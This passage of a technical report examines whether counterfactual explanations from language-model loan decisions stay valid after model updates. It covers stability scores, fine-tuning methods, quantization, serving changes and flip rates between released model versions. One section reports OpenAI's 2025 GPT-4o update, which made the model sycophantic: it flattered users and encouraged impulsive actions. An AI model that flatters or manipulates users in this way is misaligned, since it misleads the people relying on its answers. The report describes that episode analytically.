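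How well the score predicts disagreement also depends on the amount of noise used to generate the neighbours. On Diabetes with 128 examples, the correlation between stability and disagreement was 0.95 with noise set to 0.01, but only 0.33 at 0.1. Too little noise makes the neighbours almost identical to x, so the score reduces to confidence, while too much makes them no longer resemble x. Hamman and colleagues found that 0.01 worked on all their datasets, and suggest setting the noise for a new dataset from the typical distance between training examples. Checking that choice would require retraining the model, which the score is meant to avoid.

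Where the score works, it saves a lot of computation. On the Adult dataset, training one model and computing S for the whole test set took about 24 minutes, compared with 456 minutes for training 100 models.

Stability also differs from correctness, since all 40 models can agree on a wrong answer. On the hospital data, S averaged 0.87 for correct predictions and 0.57 for incorrect ones, a wider gap than for confidence. This gap is evidence that S detects errors, but not that it predicts disagreement. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) uses perturbations only to detect errors. Its method pushes the model's last internal state in the direction that makes the chosen token less likely, then trains a classifier to predict from the effect of that push whether the answer is correct.

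### What the bound guarantees

Hamman and colleagues also prove a guarantee for local stability. It concerns a target function, which they assume to be the average of the models that the fine-tuning procedure could produce. Under their assumptions,

probability that target(x) ≥ S − ε is at least 1 − exp(−kε²/32)

where ε is the amount of slack the user allows. With their 30 neighbours and ε = 0.3, the exponent is −30 × 0.09/32 = −0.084, and the guaranteed probability is about 8%. A guarantee of 95% with the same slack requires 1,066 neighbours.

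Even then, the result may be too weak to settle the decision. For input B, S − ε is 0.408, so the target could exceed it and still be below one half. S − ε stays at one half or more only if the slack is at most 0.208, and a 95% guarantee then requires 2,216 neighbours. S cannot exceed 1, so the largest useful slack is 0.5. So with 30 neighbours, the theorem can never guarantee the target's decision with a probability above 21%.

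Part of this weakness comes from the last step of the proof, which replaces an 8 in the denominator with 32 to allow for an unknown error term, ε′. This term reflects how much the fine-tuned models' outputs and slopes differ from the target's near x. If ε′ were zero, the 8 could stay, but 30 neighbours and a slack of 0.3 would still guarantee a probability of only 29%.

The theorem also applies only if ε is larger than ε′, and more neighbours don't make ε′ smaller. Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is "not directly computable" because ε′ is unknown. As with the Bayesian guarantee, the theorem concerns an average over many models, while the applicant will face only one. The support for local stability therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

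### Scoring x' instead of x

Hamman and colleagues calculate S for an ordinary input and the model's decision on it. For the loan applicant, this is the rejection at 42,000. A high score suggests that other fine-tuned models would reject her too, but it doesn't indicate whether they would approve her at 48,000. To judge the advice, the lender has to calculate S at x', with f as the probability of approval. RobX and the 2023 paper both score x' this way.

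The score at x can still be useful. If the rejection at 42,000 has a low score, the next model may approve the original application, and then the applicant would not need the advice.

The correlations in the table were measured on ordinary records and may be lower for counterfactuals. Many ordinary records are probably far from the boundary and easy to classify, so a score can rank them well just by separating the easy cases from the hard ones. Counterfactuals from a minimal search are nearly all hard cases, so the score has to rank them within a much narrower range of difficulty. Hamman and colleagues did not test counterfactuals in their language-model experiments, so how well S ranks them is unknown.

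Like RobX's score, S is not a probability of survival. To find out how often counterfactuals with an S of 0.7 survive, a lender would have to fine-tune several models and count how many do.

### When only text access is available

Adding noise to embeddings requires access to the model's internals, and Hamman and colleagues note that this limits their method to open models. A lender that rents its model can only change the text, so it could create neighbours by rewording the application, changing its layout, or slightly altering a number.

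Small changes to a number are the easiest to interpret. In the loan model used earlier, the probability of approval at an income of 48,000 is 0.562. Suppose the neighbours are the incomes 500 and 1,000 above and below it. The two lower incomes have probabilities of 0.531 and 0.500, and the two higher ones don't affect the score, so S is 0.516. At 52,000, the probability is 0.777 and S is 0.743. Income ought to affect the decision, so the score partly measures how close x' is to the boundary, which is useful because the boundary may move.

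Rewordings instead test whether the decision depends on how the application describes the facts, so they must keep the meaning the same. To check this, Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, accepts a paraphrase of a maths problem only if all the numbers are unchanged, the new text entails the original, and a language model judge confirms that the meaning is the same. Golsefid then measures how much of the text changed, because a request for a heavy rewrite often produces a light one. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) automates paraphrasing with a smaller model trained for the purpose, and uses the paraphrases to test whether a language model's answers are consistent.

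Golsefid's results also suggest a limit to this approach, because the stronger of her four models handled changes of wording, spelling and layout well. If a model approves every paraphrase with about the same probability, S is almost equal to the confidence, and the extra queries add little information. Her measure, also called "Stability", is the share of correct answers, with more weight on larger perturbations. She did not compare model versions, so there is no evidence that either measure predicts survival when the neighbours are paraphrases.

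If the service returns only a written decision, the lender has to estimate each probability by counting repeated answers, which biases the score downwards. Suppose the true probability of approval is 0.80 at x' and at every neighbour, so S should be 0.80. Chance shortfalls in the estimates lower the score but chance gains do not raise it, much as with clipping in Levy and colleagues' score. With ten runs per input, the score is about 0.14 too low on average. With 100 runs it is still about 0.05 too low, and testing a single counterfactual and its 30 neighbours would take 3,100 queries.

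### Why the score is not meant for large changes

The local stability score is meant for small variations in training, such as a new seed. Hamman and colleagues say it would be difficult to guarantee consistency under every type of model change by examining only one model. They expect that ε′ will be large, and that the score may be poor, if the training data or settings change substantially or the new models are not accurate enough.

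Dutta and colleagues question whether counterfactuals should survive a drastic change. If the economy has changed, a lender may want its new model to treat the same application differently. Also, no counterfactual can survive every possible update. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* adds that a new model can reject one chosen counterfactual while agreeing with the old model almost everywhere else. No score calculated from the old model alone can rule this out.

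An update to a commercial language model may well target a kind of argument, such as the undocumented explanation of a missed payment in the earlier example, though it is unlikely to target one applicant. If the old version approves that explanation with a probability of 0.95 however the applicant words it, the explanation's local stability is close to 0.95. Once the developer trains the model to discount such explanations, the probability falls for x' and all its paraphrases together. The old version gave these neighbours similar probabilities because it treated that kind of explanation consistently, and the update changed how the model treats it. Only comparisons of real releases can show whether the score has any value for such updates.

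## Experiments that isolate what moves a language model's decisions

A commercial release usually combines new training data, new training methods and changes to the software that runs the model. If an old counterfactual then fails, a lender can't tell which change was responsible. Researchers have studied these causes by changing one at a time. They measured decisions or accuracy on ordinary inputs, not whether counterfactuals still held, but their results give some idea of which counterfactuals are at risk.

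### A new default answer or a local change

The shift at x' has two parts. One is common to all inputs, as when an update makes the model less likely to approve anything, which amounts to a new default answer. The other is local and depends on what the input contains. The update in the worked example caused only a common shift, lowering the log-odds by 0.625 at every income. Training the model to discount undocumented explanations would cause a local shift.

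A common shift towards rejection invalidates every counterfactual for approval whose margin is smaller than the shift, but it widens the margin of counterfactuals for rejection. Suppose the lender told a successful applicant that the model would have rejected her at an income of 44,000. The log-odds of rejection at that income rose from 0.75 on the old version to 1.375 on the new one. A local shift leaves most counterfactuals valid, but it can invalidate one with a wide margin, as in the missed-payment example.

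### Training data

In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) corrupted answers in a training set of 11,265 examples and left the questions unchanged. They reversed the order of an answer's characters or words, or replaced it with the answer to a different question or one that contradicted the request. (They call the contradictory answers "counterfactual", but these are unrelated to counterfactual explanations.) They fine-tuned 23 models, with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, on versions of the set with 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers corrupted. The 280 resulting models answered 2,018 new questions, and another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the answers.

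When only a quarter of the training answers were reversed, the models wrote almost all their answers in reverse. Accuracy was still near zero after the researchers restored the character order, compared with about 45% for reversed words. Accuracy fell more gradually with unrelated answers, from about 80% to zero as their share rose. With contradictory answers, it was still around 25% at high levels of corruption. Larger models learned the contradictory pattern more readily than smaller ones.

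Reversal is an extreme case of a common shift, since a minority of examples gave the models a new default for every question. The training questions covered many subjects, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when all the errors concern one subject. Errors confined to one subject, such as a batch of mislabelled loan records, seem more likely to cause a local shift.

Scaria and colleagues report accuracy but not which answers changed. A fall in accuracy from 80% to zero means at least 80% of the answers went from right to wrong, a change researchers call a negative flip. But accuracy can stay stable even when many answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong. Scaria and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with the original models, not with models fine-tuned on clean data, so fine-tuning itself may account for part of the damage. Comparisons between levels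 of corruption avoid this problem and are good experimental evidence that more corruption does more damage.

### Training method

Developers train existing models further in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone supplies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same starting model, Qwen 2.5 3B, and the same prompts. They trained dozens of models on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, the supervised models had lost much of their earlier ability, while the reinforcement-learning models had lost almost none. Supervised fine-tuning on the science questions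 caused the same trade-off between new and earlier abilities in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in Llama and Qwen models. The table gives their results for two models, in percentage points. "Loss" is the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss |
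|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

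Both groups attribute the difference in forgetting to whether the model writes its own training answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods on the science questions. The two that trained the model on its own current answers caused little forgetting, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers, while the two that used answers from elsewhere caused more. Chen and colleagues removed other features of reinforcement learning one at a time, and forgetting stayed low in nearly every case. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written at the start of each pass through the data, which caused little or no forgetting. Because these tests changed one feature at a time, they support the explanation better than simply comparing the two methods would.

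A counterfactual about loans is therefore probably more likely to stay true if the developer teaches the model to write code by reinforcement learning than by supervised fine-tuning on outside answers. This is an inference, since neither group re-tested individual decisions. The loss of 38.5 points means that, averaged over the other tasks, at least 38.5% of answers went from right to wrong. Many answers could also have changed after reinforcement learning, even though the average improved by only 0.2 points, because newly right answers can offset newly wrong ones.

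On AlpacaEval, which tests conversation, the original Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-4 in 41.6% of comparisons. It won none after supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic puzzles and 42.0% after reinforcement learning. Losing every comparison suggests that supervised fine-tuning changed the model's default way of answering, though a win rate can't confirm this.

### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that one number predicts how much a model forgets, whichever method the developer uses. It is the KL divergence, which Duell and Fan used to compare posteriors, here taken between the old and new models' outputs:

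KL(old, new) = sum over outputs y of old(y) × log(old(y)/new(y))

Here old(y) and new(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to output y, and the measure averages the result over inputs from the new task. It needs no data from older tasks, which is useful because nobody can list everything a language model could already do.

KL measures how far the probabilities have moved, but not whether they have crossed a decision boundary. Suppose an update lowers the probability of approval from 0.56 to 0.41 for one application and from 0.95 to 0.80 for another. KL is about 0.05 for the first application and 0.09 for the second, yet only the first decision changes.

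Most of the evidence comes from a small image classifier that the researchers could retrain hundreds of times. They trained it to recognise clothes and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different sets of outputs were equally accurate. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about clothes. Changes in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, which fits the earlier point that parameter distance poorly predicts changes in decisions. In language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

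The strongest support comes from an experiment in which Shenfeld and colleagues changed only the labels. They calculated which perfectly accurate labels were closest in KL divergence to the original classifier's outputs, then used those labels for supervised fine-tuning. The classifier forgot even less than it did after reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues dispute that KL is a reliable predictor. Across 18 training runs with two small language models, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. But this figure combines tasks with very different KL values, up to 1,255 for the arithmetic puzzles and no more than 48 for general knowledge. It is fairer to compare methods within the same model and task. In all six such comparisons, reinforcement learning had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting. Chen and colleagues also used two forms of supervised fine-tuning, one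 with answers from a larger model and one with the model's own earlier answers. Between these, the form with the higher KL caused more forgetting in only two comparisons out of six. KL therefore distinguished reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning, but did not reliably rank the two supervised forms. (They estimated KL from only 100 examples, so noise may explain some of the failures.)

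A later paper, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), also found mixed results. KL rose with forgetting on one dataset but often fell as forgetting rose on another, and each correlation used only six models. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) points out that the theory explains why reinforcement learning keeps reverse KL small, which is weighted by the new model's probabilities, while most measurements of forgetting use KL weighted by the old model's.

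Experiments that limit KL during training test more directly whether KL causes forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, along with replay, which mixes in examples similar to the model's earlier training data. Together they reduced forgetting more than sevenfold, and the model learned the new task as well as it did without them. The penalty also helped without replay. Chen and colleagues found that removing a KL penalty from reinforcement learning usually made little difference. The two results are compatible because a model trained with reinforcement learning learns from its own answers and already stays close to its starting point, so the penalty has less effect.

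KL is therefore a reasonable warning sign for an update as a whole, but it doesn't show which counterfactuals will fail, because it is an average over inputs from the new task. The lender's applications may not resemble those inputs.

### Reward signals

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory and training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

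OpenAI inferred this cause without reporting an experiment that confirms it. It calls the explanation an "early assessment" and doesn't describe retraining the model without the new reward or say how many answers changed. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. If the harm came from combining the changes, experiments that change one thing at a time could miss it.

Sycophancy doesn't fully match either kind of shift. It can affect conversations on any subject, but the direction depends on what the user seems to want. If half the users hope for a yes and half for a no, the average shift could be zero even though the model has moved towards each user's preference. A counterfactual may then fail after the update if its edit changes how strongly the text favours an answer. For example, adding "I am certain I can manage the repayments" might get approval from the sycophantic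 version but not from the previous one.

The withdrawal was also an update. OpenAI finished releasing the new version on 25 April and began restoring the previous one on 28 April. A counterfactual tested between those dates could fail once the old version returned, while one from before the new version's release could become valid again.

### Compression

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory. It involves no further training on a new task, but the rounding changes the weights and therefore the log-odds.

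Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, read a model's decisions from the logits of the answer letters, as the mortgage study did. Quantizing a model, or merging the small set of extra weights from fine-tuning into the main ones, changed between 0.4% and 1.1% of its decisions without changing its accuracy. That would be about 1,200 to 3,400 of the 307,900 decisions in the full benchmark. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Flip*, found that 4-bit quantization changed 265 of 9,000 answers to questions about images, or 2.9%, with almost no change in accuracy.

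Some of these changes might have occurred without quantization. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study that counts only the changes beyond those caused by switching the software that runs the model, restarting it or changing the batch.

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) explains which decisions change. She made 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models and compared each copy's preferred next token with the original's at the same point in the same text. The share of preferred tokens that changed was close to the average total variation (median ratio 1.05). For a yes-or-no decision, total variation is the change in the probability of "yes".

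KL was a less reliable guide than total variation to the number of changed tokens. When Almeida Felicio compared compression methods across different models and texts, the method that changed more tokens had the lower KL in 11% of cases and the lower total variation in 1%. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL predicted forgetting better than total variation did. The results don't conflict, because forgetting is a loss of accuracy on other tasks, while Almeida Felicio counted changed tokens on the same text.

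A token changes when the shift towards the boundary exceeds the margin, as in the theory's survival condition. Among near-tied tokens, compression reduced the margin about as often as it increased it (the median share of reductions was 50.4%). Compression therefore comes close to the zero-mean shift assumed earlier, at least on ordinary text. Counterfactuals could do worse because of the selection effect described earlier for new seeds.

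If shifts in both directions are equally likely, Almeida Felicio's approximation for the share of changed decisions is

density of margins near zero × average size of the shift / 2

Suppose 5% of loan decisions have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, and quantization moves the log-odds up or down by an average of 0.4. About 0.05 × 0.4 / 2 = 1% of all decisions would change. If the shifts are normally distributed, their standard deviation is 0.5, as in the earlier table of fragilities. The advice to reach 48,000 would then fail 31% of the time, even though only 1% of all decisions change.

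Quantization can also produce a new default answer. *Before the Flip* reports that the scores for "yes" and "no" moved towards those the model gives when an uninformative average replaces the image, even where the answer stayed the same. This shift can reduce a counterfactual's margin unnoticed.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested whether quantization makes a model more sensitive to the order of answer options than its loss of accuracy would explain. As a baseline, the study randomly replaced some of the original model's answers until its accuracy matched the quantized model's. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 70% to 61%, for example, the share to replace is (0.70 − 0.61)/(0.70 − 0.25), or 20%. Quantized models changed their answers after a reordering no more often than this baseline. But their preference for particular answer positions changed more than lost accuracy could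 explain, especially in a model whose accuracy collapsed at 4 bits. If "A" always means approve, a new preference for "B" could make any counterfactual for approval fail.

### Changes in serving with the same weights

Decisions can also change even if the weights stay the same, though batching overturned only near-ties in the tests by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty. A model that writes out its reasoning before deciding is more exposed to such changes than one whose decision the lender reads from the next token, because a near-tie at any token can change the rest of the text. If each of 500 tokens independently changed at the 0.19% rate measured in those tests, at least one would change in about 61% of answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which the output for one prompt differed from the 58th token onwards when the server processed the prompt in a batch of eight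 instead of alone. The changed text may still lead to the same decision, but a wide margin at the end of one run doesn't guarantee the same decision in another.

Changing only the numerical precision can change the text a model generates. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) ran the same models and prompts on the same hardware in two 16-bit number formats, always choosing the most probable token. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats. They counted differences in text, so the share of changed decisions is unknown and could be much smaller.

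Du and Khan also recalculated the model's last layer in 32-bit precision whenever the leading tokens were nearly tied. On one type of hardware, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points, which is evidence that near-ties are one cause of differing outputs. The recalculation stopped helping with batches of eight or more, where rounding errors from earlier layers dominated. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the type and number of processors also affect outputs, and that using 32-bit precision throughout the model greatly reduces the differences.

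The operator can change every input at once by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. During the sycophancy episode, OpenAI edited the system prompt the night before it began restoring the old version, to reduce the harm quickly. OpenAI gives no figures for the effect, but the episode shows that a company can alter a live model's behaviour without new weights. If the new instructions tell the model to be cautious, they could cause a common shift towards rejection.

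A new chat template could do the same. The template adds the markers that separate the instructions, the user's text and the model's answer, so changing it changes every input. We can infer this effect from how the models work, but not how many decisions would change. Yan and Guo avoid such accidental differences by using the same code to build prompts for training, testing and live use.

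## Comparisons of successive released versions

Anyone with access to both the old and new versions of a model can give them the same inputs and count the differences. Most studies count negative flips, the inputs that the old version answered correctly and the new version answers wrongly. Sijie Yan and colleagues introduced the measure for image classifiers in 2020, because a classifier with better average accuracy may still fail on images that the previous version got right. Yuqing Xie and colleagues brought it to language processing in 2021. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), they required a new model to keep its negative flip rate at zero or below a set limit, then relaxed this requirement into a training term that rewards the new model for imitating the old one.

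Studies calculate the negative flip rate as a share of either all questions or only those the old version answered correctly. If the old version answers 951 of 3,000 questions correctly and the new version gets 277 of those 951 wrong, the rate is 9% by the first method and 29% by the second. The second is more comparable to a failure rate for counterfactuals, which also covers only inputs on which the old version gave the desired answer.

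Whether an update flips a prediction depends on margins, as does whether a counterfactual survives the update. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers that gain new classes with each update. The new classes reduce the margins between existing ones, so a slight shift in the boundary can overturn a prediction that was correct and confident.

### Training a new version to agree with the old one

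*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) examined models that developers adapt to a task by adding a small set of trained weights, called an adapter, to a general "base" model. When the base model changes, the developer has to train a new adapter, and this produced negative flips even when the training procedure was identical.

Their remedy is a "compatibility adapter", which starts as a copy of the new version's adapter and trains further on the same task. If the model already predicts the next token of a training example correctly, training pulls its probabilities towards those of the new version, and otherwise towards those of the old version. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The method requires examples with known answers and the weights of both versions, so a lender that rents its model can't use it.

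Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that a change from one wrong answer to another matters, because users learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes. They propose a broader count that includes these changes but still leaves out changes from wrong to right, which can also invalidate a counterfactual.

### How often correct answers flip

The most detailed comparison of released versions is *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026). It covers six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released between July 2023 and April 2025. The models always chose the most probable token, so sampling could not cause flips. The table below shows five of the updates. Sheng and Lu analysed the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because it improved the model so much.

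The table gives the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version got wrong. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams, GSM8K and MATH contain maths problems, and HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming tasks.

| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
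| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

Average accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. Mistral's accuracy on MATH rose by 1.8 points, although the new version failed more than half of the problems the old one had solved. The HumanEval figures are rough, since each is based on only 10 to 17 flips.

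Lucky guesses probably account for many of the flips on GPQA. The old versions answered 28% to 33% of its questions correctly, and random guessing among four options would get about 25% right. A new version won't reliably repeat a lucky guess. This resembles the selection effect described earlier for counterfactuals.

Negative flips are only part of the change in a model's decisions. When Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5, accuracy on the 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions rose by 2.1 points, a net gain of 63 correct answers. There were 365 negative flips, so about 428 answers must have changed from wrong to right. Together, these changes affected about 26% of the questions. The total share of changed answers is higher because some wrong answers will have changed to other wrong ones.

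### Which signals predict the flips

Sheng and Lu then tested whether any measurable signal could identify the flips without the right answers to the new version's questions. Some signals use only one version, such as its confidence, the gap between its two highest logits, or how widely its attention is spread over the input. Others compare the two versions, such as KL divergence, the change in the probability of a written answer, and the distance between the versions' internal states.

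They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen non-flip. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table gives the range of AUROC over the five updates when the signal is low confidence.

| Benchmark | Old version's confidence, items it got right | New version's confidence, same items | New version's confidence, all items |
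|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.74–0.84 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.59–0.63 |
| GPQA | 0.65–0.75 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.54–0.60 |
| GSM8K | 0.54–0.68 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.57–0.76 |
| MATH | 0.55–0.70 | 0.57–0.68 | 0.51–0.63 |
| HumanEval | 0.44–0.64 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.55–0.79 |
| MBPP | 0.48–0.70 | 0.62–0.81 | 0.57–0.61 |

On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence predicted negative flips well among questions the old version had answered correctly, but only slightly better than chance among all questions. This is probably because low confidence identifies hard questions. The old version also got many of these wrong, and a question it got wrong can't become a negative flip.

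For counterfactuals, the results on previously correct items are the better comparison. The lender knows that the old version gave the stated decision at x', so it doesn't need a separate answer key. But it has little use for the new version's confidence, because if it can run the new version on x', it can read the decision directly.

The old version's confidence is more useful because it is available before the update. For a multiple-choice question, it is closely related to the margin, and the gap between the top two logits predicted flips about as well as confidence did. The MMLU-Pro results are therefore the best evidence so far that a wide margin protects a language model's decisions through a real release. The protection was much weaker when the model had to write out a solution or a program. Sheng and Lu suggest that this is because a multiple-choice answer depends on one choice, while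 a model can write a program fluently and with high confidence throughout and still make one mistake that causes it to fail.

Margins may also stop being useful when the new version is very different. In the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, the old version's confidence predicted which correct answers on MMLU-Pro would not flip with an AUROC of only 0.30, meaning that confident correct answers were more likely to flip than less confident ones. This is possibly because a weak model can be both confident and correct by luck, for instance if it has a strong bias towards the letter "B" and "B" happens to be the right answer. The figure is imprecise because Llama 2 answered few questions correctly, but it is a reason not to rely on a wide margin when a much stronger model replaces the one that gave the advice.

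No signal worked best in every case. Sheng and Lu tested each signal by combining it with the new version's confidence and checking whether the AUROC improved. On MATH, adding the change in the probability of the new version's written answer improved the AUROC by 0.055 to 0.079 for three updates but made almost no difference for the other two. Signals that compared the versions helped most often on programming tasks, though they sometimes made the predictions worse. Combining several of them rarely beat the best single one. KL divergence therefore has a mixed record for individual answers, as it does for forgetting.

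These results can't be compared directly with the stronger-looking ones for local stability, which had rank correlations above 0.9 with disagreement on several datasets. Hamman and colleagues changed only the random seed and predicted how much 40 models would vary, while Sheng and Lu used real releases and predicted whether one particular answer would go from right to wrong. A rank correlation and an AUROC are also on different scales. Most importantly, Sheng and Lu tested no signal based on an input's neighbours, so their study doesn't show whether local stability would do better than confidence on a real release. Calculating local stability for the old versions they used would test this directly, and all of those models are open.

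### Sending risky requests back to the old version

A company that keeps both versions running could use the new one by default and send the riskiest requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests and highlighted three cases. The table compares the new version's confidence with the best signal they found that uses both versions. Choosing requests at random would catch about 10% of the flips.

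| Update and benchmark | Flips caught, two-version signal | Flips caught, new version's confidence | Accuracy change with the two-version signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma case has a clear net gain, and its 1.8 points amount to just three of HumanEval's 164 problems. The old version repaired five flips but failed two problems that the new version would have solved. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose in advance might do worse.

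A lender could protect an applicant who had followed its advice by recording which model version gave the advice and sending her new application to that version. This is a form of the frozen model that Wachter and colleagues suggested, and it doesn't require a risk signal.

### Separating real changes from noise

A service that samples its answers can produce a flip without any update. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to separate the two by asking each version the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. He compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, using models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and borrowed a test that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really changed:

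change index = (new share correct − old share correct) / standard error of the difference

A question counts as reliably changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. By this test, 15.3% of all questions improved and 12.7% deteriorated between the Qwen versions, while average accuracy rose by only 2.8 points. The paper's figures for Llama conflict. The number of changed questions is 426 in some places, but the counts of improvements and deteriorations add up to 591, so the share of Llama questions that changed is either 21% or 30%.

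The test is too lenient for questions that a model answers inconsistently. It uses one standard error for all questions in a comparison, which is small because the model answers most questions either always correctly or always incorrectly. A change of two answers in ten therefore counts as reliable. But if both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two batches of ten will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time. The standard error for such a question is 0.22, but the test uses 0.085 for Llama and 0.055 for Qwen. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that this could produce as many deteriorations as he had observed for Qwen.

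But many of the changes are too large to be noise. Among the questions that passed the test, the median change was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen. Llama 3.1 did worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology, while Qwen 3 did worse in law and better in the other three. This pattern fits local shifts better than a uniform one, and a lender can't detect it from the overall score.

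Of the questions that Qwen 2.5 got right between about 20% and 80% of the time, 95% to 100% passed the test for a change after the update to Qwen 3, some upwards and some downwards. Chance alone would not produce so many, even with a lenient test. Qwen 3 answered much more consistently than Qwen 2.5, so it got most of these questions either usually right or usually wrong. This result is the most relevant to counterfactuals because the old version is also almost evenly split between answers on a minimal counterfactual, and the new version may not be.

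Cacioli also compared his results for Llama with a single run at temperature zero. The single run found no change in 179 of the 425 questions that he classed as reliably changed. Some of these changes would not matter to a lender that acts on the preferred answer, since a fall from nine correct answers in ten to six leaves the preferred answer the same. But such a fall removes most of the margin, and the next update could change the preferred answer. Of the 329 changes that the single run did find, 83 did not pass his test. Those 83 are 25% of the flagged questions and only about 5% of the unchanged ones, although Cacioli describes the result as falsely flagging 25% of unchanged questions.

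### Score changes over three generations

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of each of four open model families: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Each model answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, fairness and safety, with three versions of the prompt. Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, compared with 2.2 points in simulations with no real change.

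Scores fell in 47.5% of the comparisons, so newer versions were not reliably better. On BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Qwen's score rose from 40.7% to 65.0% in the second generation and fell to 43.0% in the third. Using the second generation's score to describe the third would have overstated it by 22 percentage points. An auditor faces the same problem when applying Tamkin and colleagues' findings about Claude 2.0 to later versions.

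Fan and colleagues did not keep the individual answers, so we can't tell from their data which decisions changed, or how many. Answer format may explain some of the change in the scores. One of the prompts asked the model to reason before answering, but the models could write only 64 tokens, and the scoring used the last option letter in the text. A version that reasons longer could run out of tokens before answering.

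### From benchmark questions to counterfactuals

These studies show that real updates change many individual decisions, even when the average score barely moves. Their flip rates don't measure how often counterfactuals fail, and that rate could be higher or lower.

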